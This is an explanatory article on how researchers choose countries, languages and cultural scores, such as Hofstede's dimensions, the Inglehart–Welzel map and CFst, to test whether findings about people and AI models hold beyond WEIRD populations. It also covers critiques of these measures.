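# Choosing countries and cultural groups to test whether AI behaviour generalises beyond WEIRD populations

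## What the WEIRD problem is and how it reaches tests of AI

WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Three researchers at the University of British Columbia coined the label in 2010 for the societies that supply most of the participants in behavioural research. They worried that a result from one narrow group of people may not hold for others, and that researchers seldom check. Studies of artificial intelligence have the same problem, but it can enter at several points. Researchers may study a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, using a combination of English prompts, American survey data, American raters and American users, and then report a finding about "the model" or about "people" in general. Testing whether the finding holds elsewhere requires choosing other countries, languages or cultural groups. That choice limits what the test can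 show, and researchers often base it partly on published scores for national culture.

### The argument of 2010

*The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) draws on the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett's survey of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. Arnett found that 68% of the subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted solely of undergraduates on psychology courses. On these figures, a randomly chosen American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to be in a study as a randomly chosen person from outside the West.

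A narrow sample would do little harm if people everywhere responded alike, or if the sample were near the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues collected comparative experiments to see whether either condition holds, and one of their main cases is the Ultimatum Game. Two strangers play once, for real money. One proposes how to split a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Students in the United States, Europe and Asia typically offer 40 to 50% of the sum and often reject offers below about 30%, whereas a player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

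Researchers had taken this as evidence of a universal, evolved sense of fairness. Nowak, Page and Sigmund built an evolutionary model of the game and could match the student results only by letting players know one another's reputations, so they concluded that human fairness had evolved in settings where reputation matters. Field teams later ran the game in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In some of the smallest, people made low offers and did not reject them, much as the model without reputation had predicted. In a set of 15 societies, the American adults made the second-highest average offer. Henrich and colleagues point out that theorists who had seen results only from the Tsimane, forager-farmers of the Bolivian Amazon, would have seen no need to add reputation to the model.

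What the game measures is open to dispute. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agreed that psychology recruits participants too narrowly, but suggested that players in different societies may interpret the situation differently without differing deeply in their psychology. The same doubt applies to any questionnaire or prompt that a researcher uses in more than one country, because the same wording can amount to a different task in each.

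The Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, is another famous case that now looks less certain. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked the same, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. The usual explanation was that people who grow up among right-angled buildings learn to see this way. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) re-examined that explanation, and Scientific American published an article titled *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart*. But a more recent comparison of British and American city-dwellers with Namibian villagers found profound differences in visual processing, so the illusion isn't settled evidence either way.

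Psychology has been slow to broaden its samples. *Beyond WEIRD* (Apicella, Norenzayan and Henrich, 2020) cites a check of the journal *Psychological Science* for 2014 and 2017, in which roughly 95% of participants still came from WEIRD populations. By 2017, one study in four gave no information about its population. A later follow-up by Arnett, as described in the Australian medical magazine InSight+, found that just over 60% of samples were American and most of the rest came from other Western countries.

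### A reminder that others turned into a scale

Henrich and colleagues arranged their evidence as a series of contrasts: industrialised against small-scale societies, Western against other industrialised ones, and Americans against other Westerners. They warned that this was a way of presenting the data, not a single scale for ranking societies. The entry on WEIRD in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats the warning, comparing the division of humanity into WEIRD and non-WEIRD to discovering penguins and classing every other animal as "non-penguin", although cobras, robins and octopuses have little in common. The acronym also contains no theory of why people differ. Researchers have still built indices from the five traits it names, including in the replication project Many Labs 2.

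The psychologist Sakshi Ghai (2021), in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, objects to the two-way split for much the same reason: grouping together everyone outside the West misrepresents how people live. An article in the Association for Psychological Science's magazine, the APS Observer, adds that such comparisons ignore the variety within each country, and that splitting the world into Global North and Global South has the same problem. The researchers who coined the label "WEIRD" agree with these critics, and both object to how other researchers use it.

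In 2019 the anthropologists Clancy and Davis went further, arguing that the label erases people of varied identities who live in WEIRD countries, and that whiteness is what most strongly unites WEIRD research, though few researchers name it. Apicella and colleagues also attribute to them the charge that the label makes everyone else look exotic, and reply that the acronym jokingly calls the researchers' own societies peculiar, not everyone else's. That is a fair answer to the charge of exoticism, but it doesn't address the complaint about people within WEIRD countries. That complaint matters in practice for AI, because describing a group of raters as "American" doesn't specify which Americans did the rating.

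The penguin analogy implies that adding Japan to an American study shows whether the finding holds in Japan, but is weak evidence about Nigeria or Peru. This is true however culturally distant the three countries are from the United States.

### How narrow AI research is

The best counts come from two academic conferences. One is FAccT, the leading venue for work on the fairness, accountability and transparency of AI systems, where one might expect authors to take more care than most over whom they study. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) reviewed 416 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 and found 128 that used data about people whose country they could establish. Of these, 84% relied only on people from Western countries, including 63% that relied only on people from the United States. Another 7% relied only on people from outside the West, and 9% mixed the two.

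Septiandri and colleagues borrowed their method from *How WEIRD Is CHI?* by Linxen and colleagues. That paper examined CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, for 2016 to 2020 and found that 73% of its samples were Western. When Septiandri and colleagues recounted the data by paper, they found that 76% of the CHI papers had exclusively Western participants. Convenience explains much of this, since 81% of the CHI papers studied people from the country where the authors worked.

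Papers at FAccT often cover a narrow range of countries because researchers download existing datasets, so they can reproduce a national bias without recruiting any participants. Seventy per cent of the 128 papers used only existing datasets. Twenty-three used the same file of American incomes, 21 used American criminal records from the COMPAS risk-scoring dispute, and 13 used a file on 1,000 German borrowers, which helps make Germany the second most studied country at the conference.

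The headline figure covers only papers with a traceable country, and many had none. Septiandri and colleagues asked 42 dataset owners for missing details. Nineteen replied, but the country remained unknown for nine of their datasets. The figure also depends on which countries count as Western. Septiandri and colleagues followed the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who placed Turkey outside the West despite its Latin alphabet and NATO membership. They classify Japan, South Korea, Chile and Argentina as educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, but not Western. Reclassifying a few such countries as Western would hardly affect the 63% of papers that studied only Americans.

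Reviews of AI safety research count languages instead of people. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) describe a 2025 review by Yong and colleagues of nearly 300 publications, which found a persistent and growing gap between English and other languages. They fault the review for lacking a formal protocol with explicit criteria for including papers, so its exact proportions should be treated with some caution, but the direction fits what others report. In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) examined 37 benchmarks, or standard test sets, 27 of them for safety. Only seven of the 27 centre on low-resource languages, which have little digital text or few tests of their own. Native speakers wrote all the data for only eight of the 37. Mustafa and Wu searched for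 multilingual and non-English work and kept just two English-only benchmarks, so the share centred on low-resource languages is presumably smaller across the whole field.

### Four things an AI study can sample

A psychologist who wants to test a finding abroad recruits people there, but an AI researcher can vary at least four things, and "we tested it in Indonesia" can refer to any of them. Suppose an English-language study finds that a chatbot encourages a young woman to take a job overseas against her parents' wishes, and someone asks whether this holds for Indonesia.

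One approach is to ask the model survey questions about duty to parents and compare its answers with those of Indonesian and American respondents. The sample is then a *survey population*, and the result shows whose stated values the model's answers resemble, but not what advice the chatbot would give an Indonesian daughter. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites 2023 work of this kind by Atari and colleagues, who found ChatGPT's answers closest to those of people in the United States, New Zealand and Germany and unlike those of people in Africa and the Middle East.

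To find that out, a researcher would write her request in Indonesian, or write it in English and mention that she lives in Surabaya. This varies the *country or language in the prompt* and measures the model's behaviour, so no Indonesians need to take part. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) used this method with simulated groups of ten AI agents, some of which were given an alignment instruction, a prompt meant to make them behave well. Increasing the share of these agents lowered an index of harmful group behaviour in English but raised it in Japanese. The result describes models running in Japanese, and Japanese people could differ from them in any direction.

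A third researcher might show the same chatbot reply to *people who judge outputs* in Jakarta and Chicago and ask whether it is helpful, disrespectful or harmful. Any difference in their answers then comes from the judges. Only a fourth design measures the chatbot's effect on people. Here the researcher might recruit *people who use the system* in both countries, let them talk through a real decision with the chatbot, and record what they decide or how much they trust it.

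The answers can easily differ. For example, the model might resemble American respondents on the survey, give the same advice in both languages, annoy the judges in Jakarta, and still sway users there just as much as it sways Americans.

### Country proxies

Each of these designs needs a rule for deciding whether a person or a prompt counts as, say, Indonesian. The rule relies on a fact that stands in for country, called a country proxy, which is usually residence, birth, nationality or language. These proxies agree for most people but disagree for many others. A woman who was born in Morocco, holds a French passport, lives in Montreal and writes to a chatbot in English is Canadian by residence, Moroccan by birth and French by nationality. Her language could place her in any of several dozen countries, including some she may have no connection to.

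The right proxy depends on the question. Country of residence suits a study of whether a model's legal or medical advice fits local conditions. Country of birth better reflects the values people absorb in childhood, although it misclassifies someone who emigrated at age two. Nationality is mainly a legal status. A proxy that puts many people in the wrong group will usually make countries look more alike than they are, so a finding of "no difference" deserves more scrutiny when the study recorded only, say, current residence in a city with many migrants.

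Language is the easiest proxy to apply to a prompt and probably the loosest. Mustafa and Wu put the number of native Bengali speakers at about 230 million, mainly in Bangladesh and India. One of the benchmarks in their review covers 22 Indic languages for India alone. Fukui says that a language does not determine a culture, and refers instead to the conventions that a model picks up from text in that language. Yet the same paper correlates its results for 16 languages with power distance, a published country score for how far people accept inequality of power. This requires choosing a country, or an average of several, to represent English. The correlation was 0.47, with a p-value of 0.064, just short of the conventional threshold for significance, and the step from language to country adds uncertainty that the p-value does not account for.

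### What "generalises" can mean

People who say that a finding generalises may mean only that the effect has the same direction everywhere, even if its size varies. In the standard trolley dilemma from moral psychology, a bystander can save several people by an action that kills one person as a side effect. In a variant, the bystander has to use that person's death as the means of saving the others. Apicella and colleagues report a very large online study in which people in all countries were less willing to endorse the sacrifice in the variant, but how willing they were to sacrifice one life for several varied substantially from country to country. The participants all had internet access and had sought out moral puzzles online, which may have made the countries look more alike.

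The difference between the two standards matters for AI. A safeguard that reduces harmful replies in every language generalises in direction, but a company deciding whether to release the model in Swahili needs to know how large the reduction is in that language. Sometimes even the direction does not generalise. In Fukui's simulations, the alignment instruction had a large protective effect in English (a standardised difference of −1.84) and a harmful effect in Japanese (+0.77). When Fukui repeated the test on three families of models, the English benefit appeared in all three but the Japanese reversal appeared in only one, so the reversal depends on the model as well as the language.

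The remaining sense concerns what counts as harmful. Apicella and colleagues describe research among the Tseltal Maya of Mexico, who, unlike the online participants, judged allowing harm to be just as bad as causing the same harm by acting. Raters from two such groups may therefore agree on every fact about a chatbot that declines to intervene, yet disagree on whether it did wrong. A test can also leave out some harms altogether. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a model that, when answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A list of dangerous requests translated from English would be unlikely to catch this failure. Mustafa and Wu score benchmarks on this point from 0, for applying a Western list of harms everywhere, to 2, for deriving the categories locally. When both scored the same benchmarks, their scores matched exactly about half the time across all nine features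 they rated.

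## How national culture scores and cultural distances are calculated

Power distance, the country score that Fukui compared with results in 16 languages, began as a pattern in questionnaires that IBM employees filled in more than fifty years ago. Other culture scores come from surveys of teachers, middle managers or national samples of adults. Researchers reduce each country's survey answers to one or a few numbers, which discards a good deal of information. In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) give the example of Brazil and Turkey. The two countries look very similar on most of Hofstede's dimensions, but beliefs and values vary more among Brazilians than among Turks, so the choice of measure determines whether they count as near-duplicates or as a contrast.

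### Hofstede's surveys of IBM staff

Geert Hofstede ran personnel research at IBM Europe. Between 1967 and 1973 he surveyed the values of employees in IBM's subsidiaries around the world and collected about 117,000 questionnaires. His 1980 book, *Culture's Consequences*, compared employees in seven occupational categories across 40 national subsidiaries. IBM staff were not typical of their countries, but because the groups being compared did the same jobs for the same company, nationality is a more plausible explanation for differences between their averages than it would be if their work also differed. Hofstede (2013), in *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies*, calls samples of this kind matched, meaning similar in every measurable respect except nationality.

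Hofstede found his dimensions by first averaging the answers to each question within each country, which reduced each country's hundreds or thousands of respondents to one row of numbers. He then used factor analysis to find questions whose averages rise and fall together across countries. For example, in countries where employees more often report being afraid to disagree with a superior, they might also be more likely to describe their bosses as autocratic. Factor analysis would then group the two questions, and a country's score on that group would combine its averages on both.

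Hofstede had to name the groups himself, based on the questions in each. He settled on four dimensions, one of which is power distance. Of the other three, *individualism* is the extent to which a society leaves people to look after themselves and their immediate families. *Masculinity* is a preference for achievement, assertiveness and material success over modesty and quality of life, and *uncertainty avoidance* is discomfort with ambiguous situations.

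Two more dimensions came later, from other researchers' data. Michael Harris Bond, working in Hong Kong, surveyed students in 23 countries with a questionnaire based on Chinese values, which led Hofstede to add *long-term orientation*, roughly thrift and preparation for the future as opposed to loyalty to tradition. In 2010 Michael Minkov used the World Values Survey to extend this score to 93 countries. His analysis of the same survey also produced *indulgence*, the freedom a society gives people to enjoy themselves. A country's six scores may therefore combine the answers of IBM staff around 1970 with those of ordinary adults decades later. The scores also differ in how many countries they cover. *The Relevance of Culture*, a study of political trust, gives the number for individualism as 78.

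### The 2013 questionnaire and its formulas

Researchers collecting new data can use the Values Survey Module 2013 (VSM 2013), the fifth version of Hofstede's questionnaire. It has 24 questions about values, four for each dimension, with answers numbered from 1 to 5. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) explain in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* that the published country scores are based mainly on Hofstede's original survey, not on the VSM 2013. They tried to reproduce three of the dimensions with the new questions and largely failed.

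*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) reprints the six formulas from the manual. In these formulas, m07 is the average answer to question 7 in one country's sample, and C is a constant.

| Dimension | What a high score is meant to indicate | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | People accept unequal power | 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C |
| Individualism | People look after themselves and close family | 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C |
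| Masculinity | People favour achievement and material success | 35(m05 − m03) + 35(m08 − m10) + C |
| Uncertainty avoidance | People dislike ambiguity | 40(m18 − m15) + 25(m21 − m24) + C |
| Long-term orientation | People save and prepare for the future | 40(m13 − m14) + 25(m19 − m22) + C |
| Indulgence | People feel free to enjoy life | 35(m12 − m11) + 40(m17 − m16) + C |

Here is the power distance formula with invented averages for two countries. The questions are shortened from those in Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013).

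| Question | Scale | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07. In an ideal job, how important is it that your boss consults you? | 1 = utmost importance, 5 = very little or none | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 02. How important is a boss you can respect? | Same scale | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 20. How often are subordinates afraid to contradict their boss? | 1 = never, 5 = always | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 23. Should organisations avoid giving some subordinates two bosses? | 1 = strongly agree, 5 = strongly disagree | 2.4 | 2.9 |

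Country A's score is 35(2.6 − 1.8) + 25(3.4 − 2.4) = 28 + 25 = 53, plus C. Country B's is 35(1.9 − 2.0) + 25(2.6 − 2.9) = −3.5 − 7.5 = −11, plus C. Higher numbers on the importance scale mean less importance, so A's higher average on question 7 means that people there care less about being consulted. They also care more about having a boss they can respect, report more fear, and object more to having two bosses. All four differences raise A's score.

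The gap between the countries is 64 points whatever C is. If C is 20, the scores are 73 and 9, and if it is 40, they are 93 and 29. The researcher chooses C and applies it to every country in the study. *CulFiT* (2025), a paper on training language models with cultural material, describes using C to move scores into the range from 0 to 100 or to anchor new data to Hofstede's old dataset. Anchoring requires a country that appears in both datasets. For example, if the published American score is 40 and a new American sample scores −5 with C at 0, setting C to 45 brings the new American score to 40 and raises every other country's score by 45. This assumes that the new American sample should score the same as the IBM one did, which may well be false.

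Without an anchor, C is arbitrary, and so is any comparison with the published scores. Luther and Brown chose constants that centre each dimension on 50, then measured how far eight language models' scores were from the published scores of six countries. Suppose a model's answers give −10 on power distance before C is added. If C is 50, the model scores 40, which is the published score for the United States. If C is 105, the same answers give 95, which is the published score for Guatemala.

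Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, avoid the problem by comparing differences between countries, which cancels C. They had a model called JEV answer the questionnaire as Saudi and as American respondents, then compared the difference between the two profiles with the difference between the two countries' published scores. But the benchmark still depends on who answered the original surveys. In English, the model's Saudi–American difference was 87% of the gap in Hofstede's scores, measured along the direction of that gap, and 104% when they substituted another team's scores for Saudi Arabia.

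Matching matters just as much when the respondents are people. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) lists gender, age group, education and occupation as the traits to hold constant. Hofstede's example of poor matching is a 2012 article by Fischer and Al-Issa, who gave an earlier version of the questionnaire to 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in the United Arab Emirates. They were surprised that the averages differed from the IBM scores for the Arab region. Hofstede replied that the two samples were not comparable, and that they should have been surprised only if the scores had been similar. The IBM scores also came from only 141 employees across seven countries, too few per country to include in the 1980 book. He thought the student data could support a comparison of the seven groups with one another, in which Syrians scored highest on power distance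 and Egyptians lowest.

The *Values Survey Module* page on Hofstede's official website rules out using the questionnaire to study a single country or score an individual, whose answers would mostly reflect personality. According to the page, the published scores rarely change because culture is thought to shift slowly, from one generation to the next.

### The Inglehart–Welzel map

The World Values Survey (WVS) interviews national samples of adults, so its results do not depend on one company's workforce. The first wave ran in the early 1980s. By 2020, the WVS and its sister project, the European Values Study, had surveyed more than 638,000 people in 117 countries or territories, according to the blog post *Variations and trends in cultural values across 105 countries, 1980 to 2020* (2020). The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used these data to place countries on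 a chart with two axes.

The usual version of the map starts from ten survey indicators. Vivid Maps, a cartography blog, lists the five that define the traditional end of the traditional–secular axis: God is very important in the respondent's life, children should learn obedience and religious faith before independence and determination, abortion is never justifiable, national pride is strong, and there should be more respect for authority. The other axis runs from survival to self-expression. According to Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, people in societies at the survival end put economic and physical security first. They report lower well-being and poorer health, trust others less, and are less tolerant of foreigners and homosexuals. Factor analysis turns each country's results into one score per axis, and the two scores give its position on the map.

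Researchers often justify the map by the share of cross-national variance that its two axes explain, meaning how much of the difference between countries' averages they reproduce. The axes explain over 70% of this variance in the ten indicators that define them. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) overstates this result by applying the figure to WVS responses in general, which cover far more questions. In Inglehart's earlier analysis of more than twenty variables, the share was a little over half. Neither figure measures differences between people within a country.

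The names of the axes can also mislead a researcher who wants countries that differ on family duty, as in the previous section's question about an Indonesian daughter and her parents' wishes. Inglehart and Welzel list parent–child ties and deference to authority under the traditional axis, but the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the other axis as showing how independent people are of kinship obligations when they plan their lives. It would be safer to look up national answers to the specific questions about parents.

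#### Zones and quadrants

Saakyan and colleagues explain that the coloured regions on the map, called cultural zones, reflect historical, economic or religious context as well as shared values, so a country's coordinates alone don't determine its zone. This is why the Philippines is in the "Latin America" zone with Guatemala. Inglehart and Welzel argue that such history has a lasting effect. Historically Protestant societies in Europe score about half a standard deviation higher on both axes than other societies, even after allowing for their wealth and lack of communist rule. English-speaking countries, and the United States in particular, are more traditional than their wealth would predict.

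Heritage and wealth are harder to separate than the coloured regions suggest. On the traditional–secular axis, economic factors alone explain 33% of the variance between countries, cultural zones alone explain 56%, and the two together explain 76%. On the survival–self-expression axis, the figures are 76%, 53% and 79%, so adding zones to economic factors explains only three more percentage points of the variance. Researchers who pick a country from each zone will usually pick both rich and poor countries, and may mistake an effect of wealth for one of heritage.

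Some zones also started with very little data. The first three waves of the survey covered only five mainly Muslim countries, and in three of those the state had worked hard to limit the influence of Islam. To estimate a typical position for the Islamic zone, Inglehart and Welzel treated the Muslim respondents in Nigeria and India as two separate countries, bringing the total to seven.

A simpler method is to cut both axes at zero, which gives four quadrants, such as "traditional and survival" or "secular and self-expression". Saakyan and colleagues, who use quadrants in part of their work on AI safety ratings, found that existing datasets have few raters from countries that are traditional but self-expressive, or secular but survival-oriented. Quadrants are crude because they ignore how far apart countries are. A country barely above zero on both axes would share a quadrant with Sweden,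 while two nearly identical countries on either side of a line would be separated. If zero is the average of the countries analysed, as is usual in factor analysis, a country near the middle can also change quadrants when a new survey wave adds other countries.

### Cultural distance

Researchers can use Hofstede's scores to calculate a single number for how different two countries are. The most popular formula, by Kogut and Singh (1988), squares the gap between the two countries on each dimension, divides it by the variance of that dimension across countries, and averages the results. For example, a gap of 40 points on a dimension with a variance of 400 contributes 1,600/400 = 4. Dividing by the variance stops dimensions with widely spread scores from dominating. But the inputs are national averages, so Brazil and Turkey still come out close together.

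Muthukrishna and colleagues used individual survey answers to calculate cultural distance, adapting a statistic from population genetics. The fixation index, or Fst, measures the genetic difference between two populations relative to the total variation across both. The cultural version, CFst, treats survey questions as positions in the genome and answers as gene variants.

Consider a single yes/no question that 80% of people in one country and 40% in another answer with yes. Treat the countries as equal in size. If they are pooled, 60% say yes, and the chance that two randomly drawn people give different answers is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. That is the total diversity. The same chance within the first country is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and within the second it is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the average diversity within countries is 0.40. The distance is the share of total diversity that disappears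 when people are compared only with their compatriots:

CFst = (0.48 − 0.40) / 0.48 = 1 − 0.40/0.48 ≈ 0.17

The distance would be 0 if both countries had the same percentage of yes answers, and 1 if everyone in one country said yes and everyone in the other said no.

Muthukrishna and colleagues also print a formula for categorical answers that divides by the number of groups minus one. With two countries, this formula doubles the result in this example to 0.33 and gives 2 for total disagreement, although they state that the maximum is 1. Dividing by the number of groups, without subtracting one, removes the discrepancy.

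CFst has an advantage over measures based on averages when a question has three or more possible answers. For a yes/no question, it uses only the two percentages, which are also averages. If everyone in one country answers "neither agree nor disagree", while half the people in another agree and half disagree, the answers average 2 in both countries when numbered 1 to 3. A measure based on averages therefore shows no difference. The CFst distance is (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.625 = 0.6, where 0.625 is the total diversity and 0.25 is the average diversity within countries.

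To get an overall distance, Muthukrishna and colleagues calculate CFst for each question and take the mean. In the first example, the distance on one question was 0.17. If both countries split evenly on a second question, its distance is 0, and if 70% of one country and 60% of the other say yes to a third, its distance is about 0.01. The mean of the three is about 0.06, close to the published distance between the United States and Italy. The mean can therefore be small even when two countries disagree sharply on one question, if they agree on dozens of others. For a study of obedience to parents, a researcher can average only the questions on family values, using an online tool that Muthukrishna and colleagues provide.

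Their data come from the WVS waves of 2005–2009 and 2010–2014, with 170,247 respondents in 80 countries. Before calculating the distances, they merged answers in the same direction, such as "very important" and "rather important". People in some countries choose extreme options more readily than others, and merging keeps this habit from looking like a difference in belief. It also removes real differences in strength of opinion. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, a re-analysis of Many Labs 2, recalculated the distances with WVS data from 1981 to 2017.

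Some of the distances from the United States in the 2020 paper are surprising:

| Country | CFst from the United States |
|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 |
| Singapore | 0.038 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 |
| Brazil | 0.072 |
| Japan | 0.115 |
| Sweden | 0.115 |
| Norway | 0.124 |
| China | 0.150 |
| Indonesia | 0.178 |
| Egypt | 0.234 |

Japan, often used as a contrast case in cultural psychology, is no further from the United States than Sweden is. The distances rank countries, but the scale is not linear, so a distance of 0.2 does not mean twice as much cultural difference as 0.1. Two countries at the same distance from a third also need not resemble each other. Sweden and Colombia are at similar distances from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) and from China (0.186 and 0.182), but they are 0.261 apart.

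CFst works for any groups with individual survey answers, including groups inside a country. The average distance between regions is 0.01 in the United States, 0.05 in China and 0.11 in India. India's figure is about as large as the distance between the United States and Japan, so a sample from one Indian region may be a poor guide to another. Some evidence also links the distances to behaviour. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* cites work on four pastoralist groups in Kenya, where larger distances between groups predicted less cooperation between them. *Machine Learning Culture* proposes an alternative measure, which trains a computer to tell from survey answers which of two countries a person comes from. The more accurate the computer is, the further apart the countries are.

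Distance scores can't substitute for dimension scores, or vice versa. Across 59 countries, distance from the United States correlates at −0.51 with Hofstede's individualism and 0.42 with power distance, but hardly at all with masculinity or uncertainty avoidance. Countries chosen for their large distances may therefore offer little contrast on the trait under study. Language is an even weaker guide for choosing countries. Muthukrishna and colleagues tried two measures of linguistic distance, and neither correlated reliably with cultural distance from the United States.

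They also built a scale of distance from China, which correlates with far fewer of the published measures than the American scale does. They offer two explanations, which could both be true. Western societies may really be psychological outliers, or Western researchers may have chosen to measure whatever seemed unusual compared with home. Long-term orientation, which began with a Chinese questionnaire, is one of the few dimensions that correlate strongly with distance from China. This supports the second explanation, though it is only one dimension.

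### Schwartz, GLOBE and tightness-looseness

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz surveyed school teachers and university students in 38 nations for a study published in 1994. His framework describes countries by seven values. Embeddedness, which is close to collectivism, contrasts with intellectual autonomy (pursuing one's own ideas) and affective autonomy (pursuing pleasure). Hierarchy (unequal power) contrasts with egalitarianism, and mastery (changing the world to suit one's goals) contrasts with harmony (fitting into it). Other researchers calculate Schwartz-type scores from general surveys. *Country's value priorities in health crisis* scored 89 countries on four broader dimensions, using short versions of his later questionnaire from the WVS and the European Social Survey. "Schwartz scores" can therefore mean teachers' and students' scores on seven values or national samples' scores on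 four dimensions.

The GLOBE study, which Robert House and colleagues published in 2004, surveyed middle managers in 62 societies about leadership. The managers worked for local organisations in food processing, financial services and telecommunications, so the design holds industry and rank roughly constant but, unlike Hofstede's, not the employer. Managers rated their society twice on each of nine dimensions, once as it is and once as it should be. Each country therefore has two GLOBE scores for power distance, which can differ widely, and neither is the same as Hofstede's.

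In 2011 Michele Gelfand and colleagues scored 33 nations on a single scale from tight to loose, where tight societies have many strong norms and tolerate little deviance. Respondents described their country rather than themselves, for example by saying whether others would strongly disapprove if someone behaved inappropriately. In 2015 Irem Uz proposed measuring looseness by how widely a country's answers on the WVS vary, since looser norms should produce more varied answers. Muthukrishna and colleagues report correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 between the two approaches, so a country that counts as loose by one may not by the other. A single score can also hide differences within a society, which may be strict about sex but relaxed about punctuality.

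The table below describes the data behind the best-known version of each measure.

| Measure | Source population | Date of data or publication | Countries | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's dimensions | IBM employees; students and national samples for later dimensions | Surveys of 1967–1973; later dimensions up to 2010 | 40 in the 1980 book; 78 for individualism | Spread of answers within a country; most change since the surveys |
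| Inglehart–Welzel map | National samples of adults | Surveys since the early 1980s; map updated in 2023 | 117 countries or territories surveyed by 2020 | Values outside the ten indicators; spread within a country |
| CFst | National samples of adults | Surveys of 2005–2014 | 80 | Direction and subject of the difference; strength of opinion |
| Schwartz's values | School teachers and university students | Published 1994 | 38 | Adults outside education |
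| GLOBE | Middle managers in three industries | Published 2004 | 62 | Everyone who is not a manager |
| Tightness-looseness (Gelfand) | Students and working adults | Published 2011 | 33 | Differences between areas of life; what the norms require |

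## Whether Hofstede's scores are reliable and can be replicated

For decades, researchers have cited Hofstede's 1980 book or its 2001 edition thousands of times a year, and they have argued about it for almost as long. They disagree about both the published country scores, most of which come from the IBM survey, and the questionnaire used to produce new scores, now in its 2013 version. Either could be sound while the other is useless, so it matters which one a critic has tested. An AI researcher who uses the published scores to pick two countries relies only on those scores, but one who gives the questionnaire to a language model and compares its answers with the published scores relies on both.

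### McSweeney's critique and Hofstede's reply

The best-known criticism is a 2002 article in the journal *Human Relations* by the management scholar Brendan McSweeney, who called the model "a triumph of faith". McSweeney argued that the employees of one company can't represent whole nations, that many of the national samples were tiny, and that Hofstede assumed rather than showed that each nation has a single culture. Hofstede (2002) replied in the same journal later that year, in *Dimensions do not exist*.

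Hofstede defended sampling only IBM staff by arguing that he had measured differences between nations, not whole national cultures, and that any set of equivalent samples can reveal differences. If IBM staff everywhere were 15 points more individualistic than their compatriots, every country's score would be too high, but the gaps between countries would be right. This defence works only if the bias was about the same size everywhere, and it probably wasn't. Komisarof and Akaliyski point out in *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* that IBM's staff were largely educated and middle-class. That describes an average person in France, but roughly the top 5% in India. This may be why India scored as more individualistic than Greece or Argentina.

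Hofstede also had some evidence from outside IBM. While teaching at a business school in Lausanne from 1971 to 1973, he gave 362 managers from about 30 countries an English questionnaire with 17 items from the IBM survey. The main differences between countries reappeared, so they can't be due entirely to IBM or to the survey's translations. This is weak evidence, though, because there were only about 12 managers per country, all attending an international business school.

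McSweeney also doubted that IBM had a uniform company culture. Hofstede pointed to his later study of 20 organisational units in Denmark and the Netherlands. The units differed strongly in their practices but only weakly in their values. If that holds elsewhere, differences between IBM offices would not distort a survey of values much. But a study of two rich countries in the same region is a narrow basis for assuming that it does.

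McSweeney's criticism of the sample sizes stands. Hofstede stressed how well he had matched the samples but did not defend how small some of them were. According to Komisarof and Akaliyski, a country qualified for the 1980 book if it had at least eight respondents in at least four of the seven occupational categories, so 32 people could in principle be enough. Hofstede relaxed the rule for the 2001 edition and added ten countries with 56 to 132 respondents each.

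The 2013 formula for individualism shows roughly how sample size affects a score's precision. If people's answers to each question typically lie about one point from the national average, and their answers to the four questions are unrelated, a score based on 50 respondents has a 95% margin of error of about 19 points either way. With 400 respondents, the margin is about 7 points. The IBM scores used other questions, so their margins would differ, but a ten-point gap between two countries with small samples may be due to chance.

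Hofstede's argument about uniformity is stronger than McSweeney's, because calculating a national average doesn't assume that everyone in the country is alike. McSweeney's objection applies to people who treat that average as a description of each person. Hofstede agreed that nations are not the best units for studying culture, but said they are usually the only ones with data.

In the reply, Hofstede also described four large replications, each covering 15 to 32 countries, with elites, airline pilots, consumers and employees of other organisations. He wrote that replications usually confirm most of the dimensions but that "different replications confirm different dimensions". He took this as support, but it damages the model more than anything in McSweeney's list, because if a different dimension fails to replicate each time, a researcher can't know in advance which ones to trust.

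Hofstede put more weight on what he called validations, meaning correlations between his scores and outside data such as national income or spending on foreign aid. He counted about 90 significant correlations in 1980 and more than 400 by 2001. These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how many correlations people tested. Someone who tests 1,000 pairs of unrelated variables at the usual 5% threshold will find about 50 significant results by chance. Hofstede accepted that his dimensions are only constructs, and that researchers should drop them when they stop explaining and predicting behaviour.

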